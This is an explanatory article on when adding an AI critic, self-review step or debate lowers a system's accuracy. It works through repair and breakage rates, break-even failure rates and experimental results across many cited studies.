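# When adding an AI critic makes the overall system less accurate

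## What is an AI critic, and what counts as making a system worse?

An AI critic is a model that comments on an answer, a program or a decision so that someone can improve it. Software teams use critics to review code, mathematicians use them to look for gaps in proofs, and some critics monitor other AI systems and intervene when they seem likely to fail. Sometimes the final result is less accurate than it would have been without the critic, because the criticism introduces more errors than it corrects.

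For example, a hotel's booking system might have to count the nights in a stay from 28 February to 3 March 2028. One model answers four, which is correct because 2028 is a leap year. A second model reviews the answer and objects that February has 28 days, so the stay must be three nights. The first model then changes its answer to three, and the hotel sends out a wrong bill. Without the review, the bill would have been correct.

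The model that answered "four" is the writer, and the model that objected is the critic. The recipient is whoever receives the critique and decides the final answer, which here is the writer. The objection was a false alarm, meaning a critique that reports a fault in correct work. A false alarm does damage only if the recipient acts on it.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a model checks itself. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) prompted one model to write an answer, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback, for up to four rounds. When the model gets no outside information during this process, such as a test result or a retrieved document, the usual name for it is intrinsic self-correction, a term from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

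A second model can do the reviewing instead. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a program and another inspected it without running it. The reviewer also wrote the final version, so it was both critic and recipient. A second model can also monitor an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small critic estimated after each step how likely the agent was to fail. When the estimate exceeded a threshold, normally 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to what the agent read next.

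Several models can also criticise one another in a debate. *The Cost of Consensus*, a 2026 study, put ten copies of the same model in a group, let them exchange their reasoning for three rounds, and then took a vote. Each model in such a group is writer, critic and recipient at once, so it is hard to tell which model's criticism caused which change.

Finally, a model can give its critique to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of texts, and people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more. In many other trials, the model gives the person its own answer instead of critiquing theirs. The danger is much the same, because a person who was right can still be persuaded to change their answer.

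Whether checking helps can depend on whether a stronger model does it or a model checks its own work. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, took four attempts at each problem from small models and asked a checker to pick among the answers. When the checker was a stronger model, it beat a majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points on three sets of problems. When the small models checked their own work, with the same prompt, candidate answers and decision rule, they did worse than the vote by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points.

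### Why people add critics

Spotting an error often looks easier than avoiding one. For example, one of the test tasks that Saunders and colleagues used was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them for a long formula can take a lot of searching, but a critic can refute a bad solution by pointing to just one clause that comes out false.

Some direct evidence suggests that checking a solution is easier than producing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then a very weak model, got 15.7% of questions right, yet a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its critiques.

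Agreement rates like these can mislead because they combine verdicts on right and wrong answers. A critic that sees mostly wrong answers can score well by objecting to nearly everything, but whether it does harm depends on how it treats the right ones. Models are also not always better at checking answers than at generating them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which they were better at generating, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points to a similar result in software testing, where models wrote expected test results more reliably than they could tell which ones were correct.

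Early systems reported large gains. Madaan and colleagues found an average improvement of about 20 points across seven tasks, but almost none in mathematics. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model write tests for its own code, explain any failures in words and try again. This raised GPT-4's score on one set of Python problems from 80% to 91%, but lowered it on another set from 80.1% to 77.1%.

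Critics have improved results since then, strikingly so in mathematics. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop of solving, fault-finding and revising that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. An optional step in the loop reviews the critic's report and removes groundless complaints. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a checking system in which one agent proposes errors and another tries to validate them. This system found an error in a number theory manuscript after twelve rounds of review by three leading AI systems had found nothing. These are selected successes, but they show why it wouldn't be sensible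 to abandon critics altogether.

### Counting repairs and breakages

Showing that a critic did harm requires tasks with right or wrong answers, and a record of each answer before and after the critique. This rules out many results, including several of the biggest gains in *Self-Refine*, which came on tasks such as improving a dialogue response and were measured by which version people or another model preferred.

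Each task then falls into one of four cells. The counts below come from Xiang and colleagues and cover 116 programming problems, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the drafts and GPT-5.5 reviewing them.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review (106) | 93 stayed right | 13 broke |
| Wrong before review (10) | 3 repaired | 7 stayed wrong |

The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that end up right, here 3 of 10, or 30%. The breakage rate is the share of right first answers that end up wrong, here 13 of 106, or about 12%. The repair rate was more than twice the breakage rate, but the pass rate still fell from 91.4% to 82.8% after the review because far more first answers were right than wrong. A critic with repair rate r and breakage rate b lowers accuracy whenever the share of first answers that are wrong is below b/(b+r).

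Terms vary between papers. Vasudev and colleagues count "recoveries" and "disruptions", Xiang and colleagues count "fixes" and "regressions", and elsewhere breakage is called "corruption" or "vulnerability". The denominators also vary, which is a bigger problem. Xiang and colleagues report a regression rate of 11.2% for this pairing because they divide the 13 breakages by all 116 tasks, not by the 106 that started out right.

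A change in accuracy alone can hide how many answers a critic repaired and how many it broke. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own drafts in the same experiment, it repaired three and broke three, so the score did not change. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) compared unfiltered feedback with a narrower kind. In the main pilot, the unfiltered feedback repaired five wrong answers and the narrow feedback repaired one, but the narrow feedback broke none, and the final scores differed by at most one question. Someone choosing between those two critics would want to know whether leaving a wrong answer uncorrected or breaking a correct one does more harm.

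The cell for answers that stay wrong also mixes two situations. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) separates cases where the recipient ignored the critique and kept the same wrong answer from cases where it switched to another wrong answer. A better critic may not help if the recipient ignores its critiques.

False alarms should be counted separately from breakages, because many never lead to one. In *LEDGE* (2026), a critic inspected computer-generated pictures and decided which needed editing. It sent 65 of 888 correct pictures for editing, a false alarm rate of 7.3%. The editing spoiled 23 of those, so the breakage rate was only 2.6%. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) looked at 52 initially correct answers. A model reviewing its own work wrongly rejected 18 of them. A reviewer from a different model family wrongly rejected one, and no correct answer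 was damaged under that reviewer.

A critic's false alarm rate depends partly on what it has to produce. Saunders and colleagues made their model give a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used separate scores to estimate whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was good. A system that requires a critique of every answer but doesn't filter critiques this way will produce false alarms.

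A critic's effect is harder to measure on agents, because once the critic has interrupted a task halfway, there is no finished first answer to compare with. Vasudev and colleagues therefore ran the same tasks with and without the critic and compared the outcomes. This is the right comparison, but it is noisier. An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next even without a critic, so some apparent repairs and breakages will be due to chance.

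### Worse than what?

A critic causes the harm discussed here when the same recipient does worse on the same tasks with the critic than without it. Studies often report two other comparisons, and either is easy to mistake for evidence of harm.

One comparison is between the whole system and the critic working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's predictions 69%. The combination was less accurate than the AI alone, but the predictions made people 14 percentage points more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement over the person alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both the person and the AI "synergy".

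On average, the research finds augmentation without synergy: people working with AI do better than people alone, but not better than the stronger of the two working alone. The newest synthesis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, they scored 0.35 standard deviations below the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between experiments, so the advice may have hurt in some cases despite the average gain over people alone.

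Code review also shows why a critic should be judged against the writer working alone. Xiang and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. Opus writing alone reached 91.4% at about half the cost per task, so a developer with access to Opus has little reason to use the pairing, but the critic still greatly improved GPT-5.5's results. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's drafts instead, the pass rate fell by almost nine points, to 82.8%. Because that is still 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 managed alone, comparing the result with the critic by itself would make the review look like a success.

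The remaining comparison is between criticism and other uses of the same amount of computation. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, points out that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, while a plain answer takes one. The obvious alternative is to use those calls for independent attempts and keep the most common answer. Mirzaei tested seven methods on small models, not all of them involving criticism, and none was reliably better than this kind of voting when given the same amount of computation. In ten of the 36 comparisons the method was reliably worse than voting, and all ten involved a model inspecting its own output. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) reports that a newer revision method matched voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored lower on the other two, by up to 7.3 points.

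If a system with a critic is less accurate than a vote over the same number of responses, that is a reason to use the compute differently, but it does not show that the criticism made any answer worse. Huang and colleagues tested debate among three copies of a model on school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Two rounds of debate, which used nine responses, raised that to 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The single answer is the wrong baseline for judging the criticism in a group like this, because having three answers to choose from helps on its own. A vote over three independent answers, without debate, scored 82.5%, so the criticism itself accounts for about half a point.

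## How can an accurate critic still lower final accuracy?

Suppose a critic flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so 90% of its verdicts are correct. The recipient revises every flagged answer. It corrects half of the flagged answers that were wrong. Of those that were right, it makes 60% wrong and reaches the right answer again for the rest after reworking the problem. The table shows the results for 2,000 answers from each of two writers.

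| | Writer at 95% | Writer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 100 | 800 |
| ...that the critic catches | 90 | 720 |
| ...that the recipient repairs | 45 | 360 |
| Right first answers | 1,900 | 1,200 |
| ...that draw a false alarm | 190 | 120 |
| ...that the recipient breaks | 114 | 72 |
| Final accuracy | 91.6% | 74.4% |

The critic and the recipient behave identically in both columns, but accuracy falls by more than three points with the better writer and rises by more than fourteen with the weaker one. Because the better writer makes few errors, most of the critic's alarms are about correct answers: 190 of 280 are false, compared with only 120 of 840 for the weaker writer.

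### The break-even failure rate

Let f be the failure rate of the first answers, r the repair rate and b the breakage rate. Repairs add f·r to accuracy and breakages take away (1−f)·b, so:

change in accuracy = f·r − (1−f)·b

Accuracy does not change when f·r = (1−f)·b, which rearranges to f = b/(b+r). In the example, r is 0.45 and b is 0.06, so the break-even failure rate is 0.06/0.51, or about 12%. One writer fails 5% of the time, below that rate, and the other fails 40% of the time, well above it.

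This follows from counting outcomes, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks with a complete record of outcomes before and after the critique. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expressed it equivalently, writing final accuracy as a weighted average of r and 1−b. Vasudev and colleagues stated it in February 2026 for critics that interrupt agents. In July 2026, *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang) gave an equivalent rule for programs that a model revises repeatedly: another revision does harm on average once accuracy exceeds r/(r+b).

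The requirement gets much harder to meet as the writer improves. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that breaking even takes a repair rate three times the breakage rate when the writer is 75% accurate, and nineteen times when it is 95% accurate. Since no repair rate can exceed 100%, any breakage rate above one in nineteen (about 5.3%) lowers final accuracy when the writer is at 95%. The breakage rate in the example is 6%, so even a recipient that repaired all 100 wrong answers couldn't make up for breaking 114 right ones.

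Real models show the same effect. Yang and colleagues asked models school mathematics questions, then asked the same questions again. GPT-4 Turbo changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it had far more errors to correct and corrected a larger share of them. High initial accuracy doesn't always lead to a loss, though. Qwen-Max rose from 96.1% to 96.4% because it changed only about one in a thousand of its right answers to a wrong one.

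When a paper reports only the totals, the formula can still limit how many right answers could have been broken. In one of Huang and colleagues' self-correction tests, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so Reitich calculates that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. It could have corrected any number of the nine wrong answers, from none to all.

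### What the two rates are made of

For a wrong answer to end up right, the critic has to notice the error, the recipient has to act on the critique, and the revision has to succeed. A right answer breaks through a similar sequence:

r = detection × acceptance × successful repair

b = false alarm × acceptance × damage

Each factor is a share of the cases left after the previous step. In the example, r is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 and b is 0.1 × 1 × 0.6. The critic's accuracy affects only the first factor in each product. If the critic caught every error instead of 90% of them, the writer that starts at 95% accuracy would still fall to 91.8%. To prevent the loss by reducing false alarms alone, the critic's false alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to just under 4%.

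If the recipient ignored half of all alarms at random, r and b would both halve. The loss would halve too, but the break-even rate would stay at 12%, so ignoring alarms indiscriminately can't turn a loss into a gain. The recipient has to tell true alarms from false ones. A recipient that accepted every true alarm and dismissed four in five false ones would raise the same writer's accuracy from 95% to 96.1%.

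Gao and colleagues tested how recipients respond to misleading reports by giving them correct programs for 27 tasks, along with lists of test failures from earlier, faulty versions. A model with 7 billion parameters broke the program in 12 of 135 attempts, and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family broke it in 34. With up-to-date reports, the counts were 5 and 4. The difference between the two models could be due to chance, but the harm from outdated reports was statistically significant for the larger one. Gao and colleagues note that an experiment with a single recipient can't separate how informative a critique is from how readily the recipient responds to it.

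*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates repair into detecting an error, locating it, and correcting it. A model may detect that a proof is wrong without identifying which line to change. The paper also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. If that is right, repair helps a better writer less, because there are fewer errors to fix and a smaller share of them can be fixed.

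A critic that correctly flags an agent's error can still break a run that would have succeeded. *When to Intervene?* (2026) documents agents that make an error partway through a task and then fix it themselves in later steps. A critic may interrupt such an agent before it recovers. For agents, a false alarm must therefore mean an alarm on a run that would have succeeded, whether or not the latest step was a mistake.

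It is also hard to change one rate without changing the other. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a prompt that pushed it to find faults in its answers. Averaged over three sets of questions, the model's repair rate rose from 29% to 49%, but its breakage rate also rose, from 9% to 32%. Those averages imply that the break-even failure rate rose from about 24% to 40%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered the repair rate to 15% and the breakage rate to 4%.

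### More rounds of criticism

With r and b fixed at 0.45 and 0.06, repeated rounds move any writer's accuracy toward r/(r+b), or 88.2%. The weaker writer goes from 60% to 74.4%, then 81.5%, then 84.9%, while the better writer goes from 95% to 91.6%, then 89.9%, then 89.0%. At 88.2%, a writer is exactly at the break-even failure rate, so repairs and breakages cancel out. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1−r−b, here 0.49, which removes about half of it.

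Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, developed this model and tested it over five rounds. They used r and b, measured in a single round, to predict the whole accuracy curve, and their predictions closely matched the results across a range of models and tasks. They also chose Llama3-8B's first answers to set its starting accuracy anywhere from zero to 100%, and its accuracy converged on the same final value each time. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on mathematics problems, the final value was below the model's starting accuracy, so its accuracy fell towards that value.

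In those experiments the model saw only its latest answer and got the question again. In other set-ups, repeated revision can lower accuracy. Gao and colleagues made a model revise faulty programs three times, showing it up-to-date test results each time. After one revision 82.0% of the programs were correct, after two 67.3%, and after three 69.3%. The share that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3%, so 16% of the programs had been correct earlier but were wrong after the third revision.

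All 150 programs began wrong, and the first revision fixed 123 of them, a repair rate of 82%. The second fixed only 4 of the remaining 27, or 15%, and broke 26 of the 123 that were already correct. A plan for the second round based on the first round's repair rate would have greatly overestimated the number of programs fixed.

One reason for such a drop is that the easy errors are fixed first. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten rounds of revising programs, and 53% of the total improvement came in the first round. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. After a round or two, most of the remaining failures are on tasks the model can't do. In around 38% of the cases that never recovered, the model repeated the same wrong program for all ten attempts.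 Showing the model its full revision history raised that to about 49%. The breakage rate could fall for a similar reason, since right answers that survive one challenge may be the ones the recipient is surest of.

The repair and breakage rates also depend on the tasks and on what the recipient sees. Reitich had one model write two answers to each of 1,319 mathematics problems and another model choose between them. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0% overall, but it fell from 53.7% to 51.5% in the group of problems with the most sentences, which had the highest failure rate before the choice. In that group, the estimated repair rate was 4% and the breakage rate was nearly 8%. Reitich picked this grouping after looking at six, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a critic must help wherever the writer is weak.

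A second experiment by Reitich changed only what the recipient saw. A model asked to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests broke 28 of them. When it also saw material that a different model had written for the task, it broke 100. So r and b are not fixed traits of a critic or a recipient, and anyone who changes the prompt, the models or the mix of tasks needs to measure them again.

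### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on critics often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk of failure than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. A critic that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every failed run above every successful run scores 1.

The critic in the worked example, which gives only yes-or-no verdicts, scores 0.90 with both writers, even though accuracy falls three points with one and rises fourteen with the other. The score is always based on comparing one failure with one success, so it is the same whether failures make up 5% or 40% of the runs. It also covers only the critic's verdicts, not what the recipient then accepts, repairs or damages. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues studied could therefore score 0.94 and still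 lower one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

AUROC also summarises the critic's performance over every possible threshold, while a working system uses only one. Two critics with the same AUROC can have quite different false alarm rates at the chosen threshold.

The share of alarms that are true is more informative, because it does depend on the failure rate. In the example, it is 32% with the better writer and 86% with the weaker one. If a recipient repairs half of the wrong answers it revises and breaks 60% of the right ones, acting on alarms improves accuracy only when more than about 55% of them are true. This threshold depends only on the recipient, so testing the critic alone won't reveal it.

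### When chance looks like breakage

Some apparent breakages would have happened without a critic. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task. If it runs twice, on average it will fail the second time on 40% of the tasks it completed the first time, and succeed on 60% of those it failed. If an evaluator used an inert critic in the second run, they would record these changes as a 40% breakage rate and a 60% repair rate. The breakages and repairs cancel out, so the measured change in accuracy is still right on average, but both rates come entirely from random variation between runs.

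Real agents aren't that random, since they nearly always complete some tasks and nearly always fail others, but their results still vary a lot. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on real software problems. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in an average run, but only 49.1% in five runs out of five. Across ten identical runs, the gap between an agent's lowest and highest scores on the whole benchmark was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Results varied even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most probable next word. Scores on a single task can vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another.

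One of the agents that Vasudev and colleagues tested succeeded 57% of the time without a critic. They calculated that picking the better of two attempts, with perfect hindsight, would raise this to 68%. If both attempts were ordinary runs, the second must have rescued 11 tasks in every 100 and, by symmetry, lost about 11 that the first had completed. Simply rerunning the agent would then turn about 19% of successes into failures. In one batch of 100 tasks with the critic switched on, 11 of 58 successes became failures, which is also 19%.

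In that batch, 11 successes became failures and seven failures became successes, a net loss of four tasks. If each of the 18 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly half the time, so the batch on its own is weak evidence that the critic did harm. The 26-point loss in another agent is far too large to attribute to chance.

Small counts also make results for written answers uncertain. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, unfiltered feedback turned 3 of 124 right answers wrong and the narrower feedback turned none wrong, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

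A retry can also succeed by chance rather than because of the feedback. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, had small models retry Python tasks up to eight times after failing tests. Showing the smallest model its failed program and the test output raised its success rate by 12.2 points over a single attempt, to 68.8%. Asking the original question again, with no mention of the failure, raised it to 74.9%. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback came from having more attempts, and seeing the failed program made the model less accurate than asking again without it. For the largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, the two methods performed about equally well.

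The remedy is to measure how much the results change without the critic. An agent can be run without the critic at least twice and the runs compared. For a written answer, the recipient can revise it with no critique or an empty one. Only breakages beyond that level can be attributed to the criticism.

### When errors have different costs

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, but some errors may matter more than others to the people using a system. Someone checking software for security holes might accept several needless changes that break a feature, if ordinary testing will catch them, in exchange for finding one hole that would otherwise have reached customers.

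Let V be the value of repairing a wrong answer and C the harm from breaking a right one. The critic's average value per task, ignoring the expense of running it, is f·r·V − (1−f)·b·C. For the writer with 95% accuracy, the critic repaired 45 answers and broke 114. This lowers accuracy, but the critic is still worth having if missing an error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as breaking a right answer.

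By the same reasoning, a critic that raises accuracy can still do more harm than good. With the writer at 60% accuracy, there were five repairs for every breakage. That may not be enough if each breakage takes down a working payment system and each repair fixes a typo on a help page.

Unfiltered arithmetic feedback led to four more repairs and three more breakages than narrow arithmetic feedback. If those counts are representative, unfiltered feedback is the better choice whenever the benefit of a repair is more than three quarters of the harm of a breakage.

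## Do models spoil their own correct answers when asked to check them?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often spoiled their own correct answers when asked to check them. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and reported any problems, then answered again using the review. It could repeat the review once, and the researchers never told it whether its answer was right. The table shows the percentage of right answers at the start, after one review and after two.

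| | School mathematics | Common-sense multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

Accuracy was lower after two reviews in all eight comparisons, though GPT-4 Turbo's losses were only two or three questions out of 200. On the mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. It changed roughly 330 answers and ended up with about 16 fewer right ones, so most of the changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. The loss was much larger on the common-sense questions, where GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. It must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong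 options in these questions often look relevant, so asking a model to look for problems can push it towards one of them.

Earlier studies had reported gains from this kind of review, but two of them, including the one by Shinn and colleagues, used the known correct answer to decide when to stop. Under that rule a right answer is never reviewed, so the breakage rate is zero by design. When Huang and colleagues applied the rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But random guessing would do almost as well. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two different random picks from the other four would fix half of the errors and bring the score to 87.9%.

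Another early gain came from a weak first prompt. In a writing task from *Self-Refine*, the review prompt described the requirements more fully than the original request did. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the original request, the first drafts scored 81.8%, compared with 61.1% for reviewed drafts under the old prompts. Reviewing the better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

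### The wording of the request

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the 2023 prompts had encouraged models to change correct answers. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that you would find a snake in tall grass in a field. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it responds that snakes also live in forests and changes the answer to "tropical forest". When asked instead whether the answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps the original.

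With neutral prompts and a temperature of zero, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or to 76.49% when it was prompted to give its reasons before its verdict. Those are gains of one and seven questions out of 1,221. The reply's results are therefore good evidence that the wording caused GPT-3.5's collapse, but much weaker evidence that the review was worth doing.

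Some models lose accuracy even when the prompt is worded neutrally. Huang and colleagues also asked models to verify whether their answers were correct, again at temperature zero. On math questions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200, while Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 41.5%.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a larger test of prompt wording. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, then reviewed those same answers under five different prompts. On average, all five prompts lowered accuracy, including two that encouraged the model to keep its answer. The neutral prompt lowered it the least. Prompts that pushed for a change increased the number of correct answers spoiled more than the number of wrong answers fixed.

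Zhang also tested review on 82 combinations of model and task, covering 29 models whose weights anyone can download. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of them: 20 of 28 on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Review can lower accuracy even when it spoils few right answers. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 of 349 wrong answers (35%) and spoiled 159 of 2,921 right ones (5.4%). At those rates, review raises accuracy only if more than about 13% of first answers are wrong, but only 11% were.

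Some of Zhang's mathematics results need more caution. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points from review, the largest gain in mathematics, but it started at 17.4%. The same model scores 86.2% on the same questions in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026). A gap that large probably comes from how Zhang's test prompted the model or extracted its answers. If so, much of the gain may be a recovery from a faulty first round.

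### Repairs that only change the format

A scoring program marks a response wrong if it can't find a final answer, for example because the model ran out of space before stating one. If the second response states the correct answer, the program records a repair even though the model never changed its answer. If only the first response states the correct answer, the model appears to have spoiled it.

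In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated the questions on which the model's answers before and after review were both readable from the rest. A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters appeared to gain 14.5 points from reviewing its answers to multiple-choice exam questions, but changes between readable answers accounted for only 0.8 of those points. As a check, they forced the model to end its existing reasoning, from both before and after review, with one of the option letters, and the gain shrank to 5.3 points.

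Losses can be just as misleading. A 2-billion-parameter model seemed to lose 21.3 points on school mathematics when the prompts often led to cut-off responses, but it lost 1.7 points with better prompts and more room to respond.

After Chen and colleagues excluded unreadable answers, the two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, still lost between 2.3 and 5.3 points in five of six tests when they reviewed their own answers. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters changed fewer than 1% of their answers on most tasks, so review neither helped nor hurt them much, though they made small but real gains on trivia questions. Two far larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, showed no net change between readable answers in any of five tests, but those tests had many unreadable answers.

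The review prompt in these tests was mild, asking models to fix errors if needed and otherwise keep their answers. Many current models seem to respond to such a prompt by leaving their answers alone. This is safe, but it wastes the computation spent on the review.

### Tasks with something to check

Models change more answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, when the tasks are harder and the review is more demanding. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models from five families or sizes on logical formulas, difficult reasoning puzzles, expert-level exam questions and word games. For the puzzles and exam questions, the model first wrote a critique and then a new answer. The paper's critique prompt for the puzzles told the model not to assume that its answer was right or wrong, and to report an error only if it could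 name a specific mistake. If the critique found none, the model was supposed to keep its original reasoning.

They recorded changes in both directions, so the repair and breakage rates can be calculated. The table covers three of the models.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Repair rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 74% | 0% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68% | 0.5% |
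| | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 20% | 38% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 11% | 8% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 → 85.1 | 25% | 3% |
| Expert exam questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 12% | 77% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17% | 63% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 → 35.4 | 16% | 27% |

The logical formulas are the clearest success. The prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one, and a correct solution passes every check, so the model has little reason to change it. On the puzzles, the model had less to check its answers against. Even with the carefully neutral prompt, Claude Haiku changed 53 of its 140 correct puzzle answers to wrong ones and corrected 51 wrong answers.

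On the exam questions, review helped every model, even though most of them changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, because they had few right answers to begin with. Haiku spoiled 17 of its 22 right answers but corrected 22 of its 178 wrong ones. The questions were multiple-choice and Haiku initially got only 11% right, so many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, which can easily change on a second attempt.

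Stav and colleagues then asked two other models to rate 23 kinds of puzzle by how easy their answers were to verify. Puzzles rated easier to verify tended to gain more from review (a correlation of 0.65). Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points on average, while film recommendations lost 4.3 and sarcasm detection lost 3.4. Those last two tasks offer little to verify, so the model may just be replacing one judgement with another. Something similar may happen with video. *RiskCueBench* (2026) reports that self-correction lowered accuracy by 15 to 26 points when models predicted risks from early visual cues, sometimes because they replaced a correct first judgement with speculation.

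Frequent revision alone does not reliably indicate that a model is making its answers worse. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed its clue in 85% of turns, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gained accuracy on every task it attempted, but Google retired it partway through the experiments. Its results show that a strong model can review its own work without a net loss of accuracy, but they don't establish how its successors behave.

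Self-review has helped less with longer written work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including law questions and essays, and scored the responses against checklists. Over five rounds of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. These are net changes, so the models could have fixed many errors and introduced many others. When the models were told which checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from about 19% to 98.4%. That help came from the answer key, as did the stopping rule in the early studies.

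### Sorting tasks by their first score

*The self-critique paradox* (2025), from the data company Snorkel AI, describes a small test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini worked on 50 visual reasoning tasks and went through five rounds of critique and revision. On tasks where Claude had scored at least 75% in the first round, its average fell from 98.1% to 56.9%. On tasks where it had scored below 35%, its average rose from zero to 60%. The company advises skipping critique on easy tasks and using three to five rounds on hard ones.

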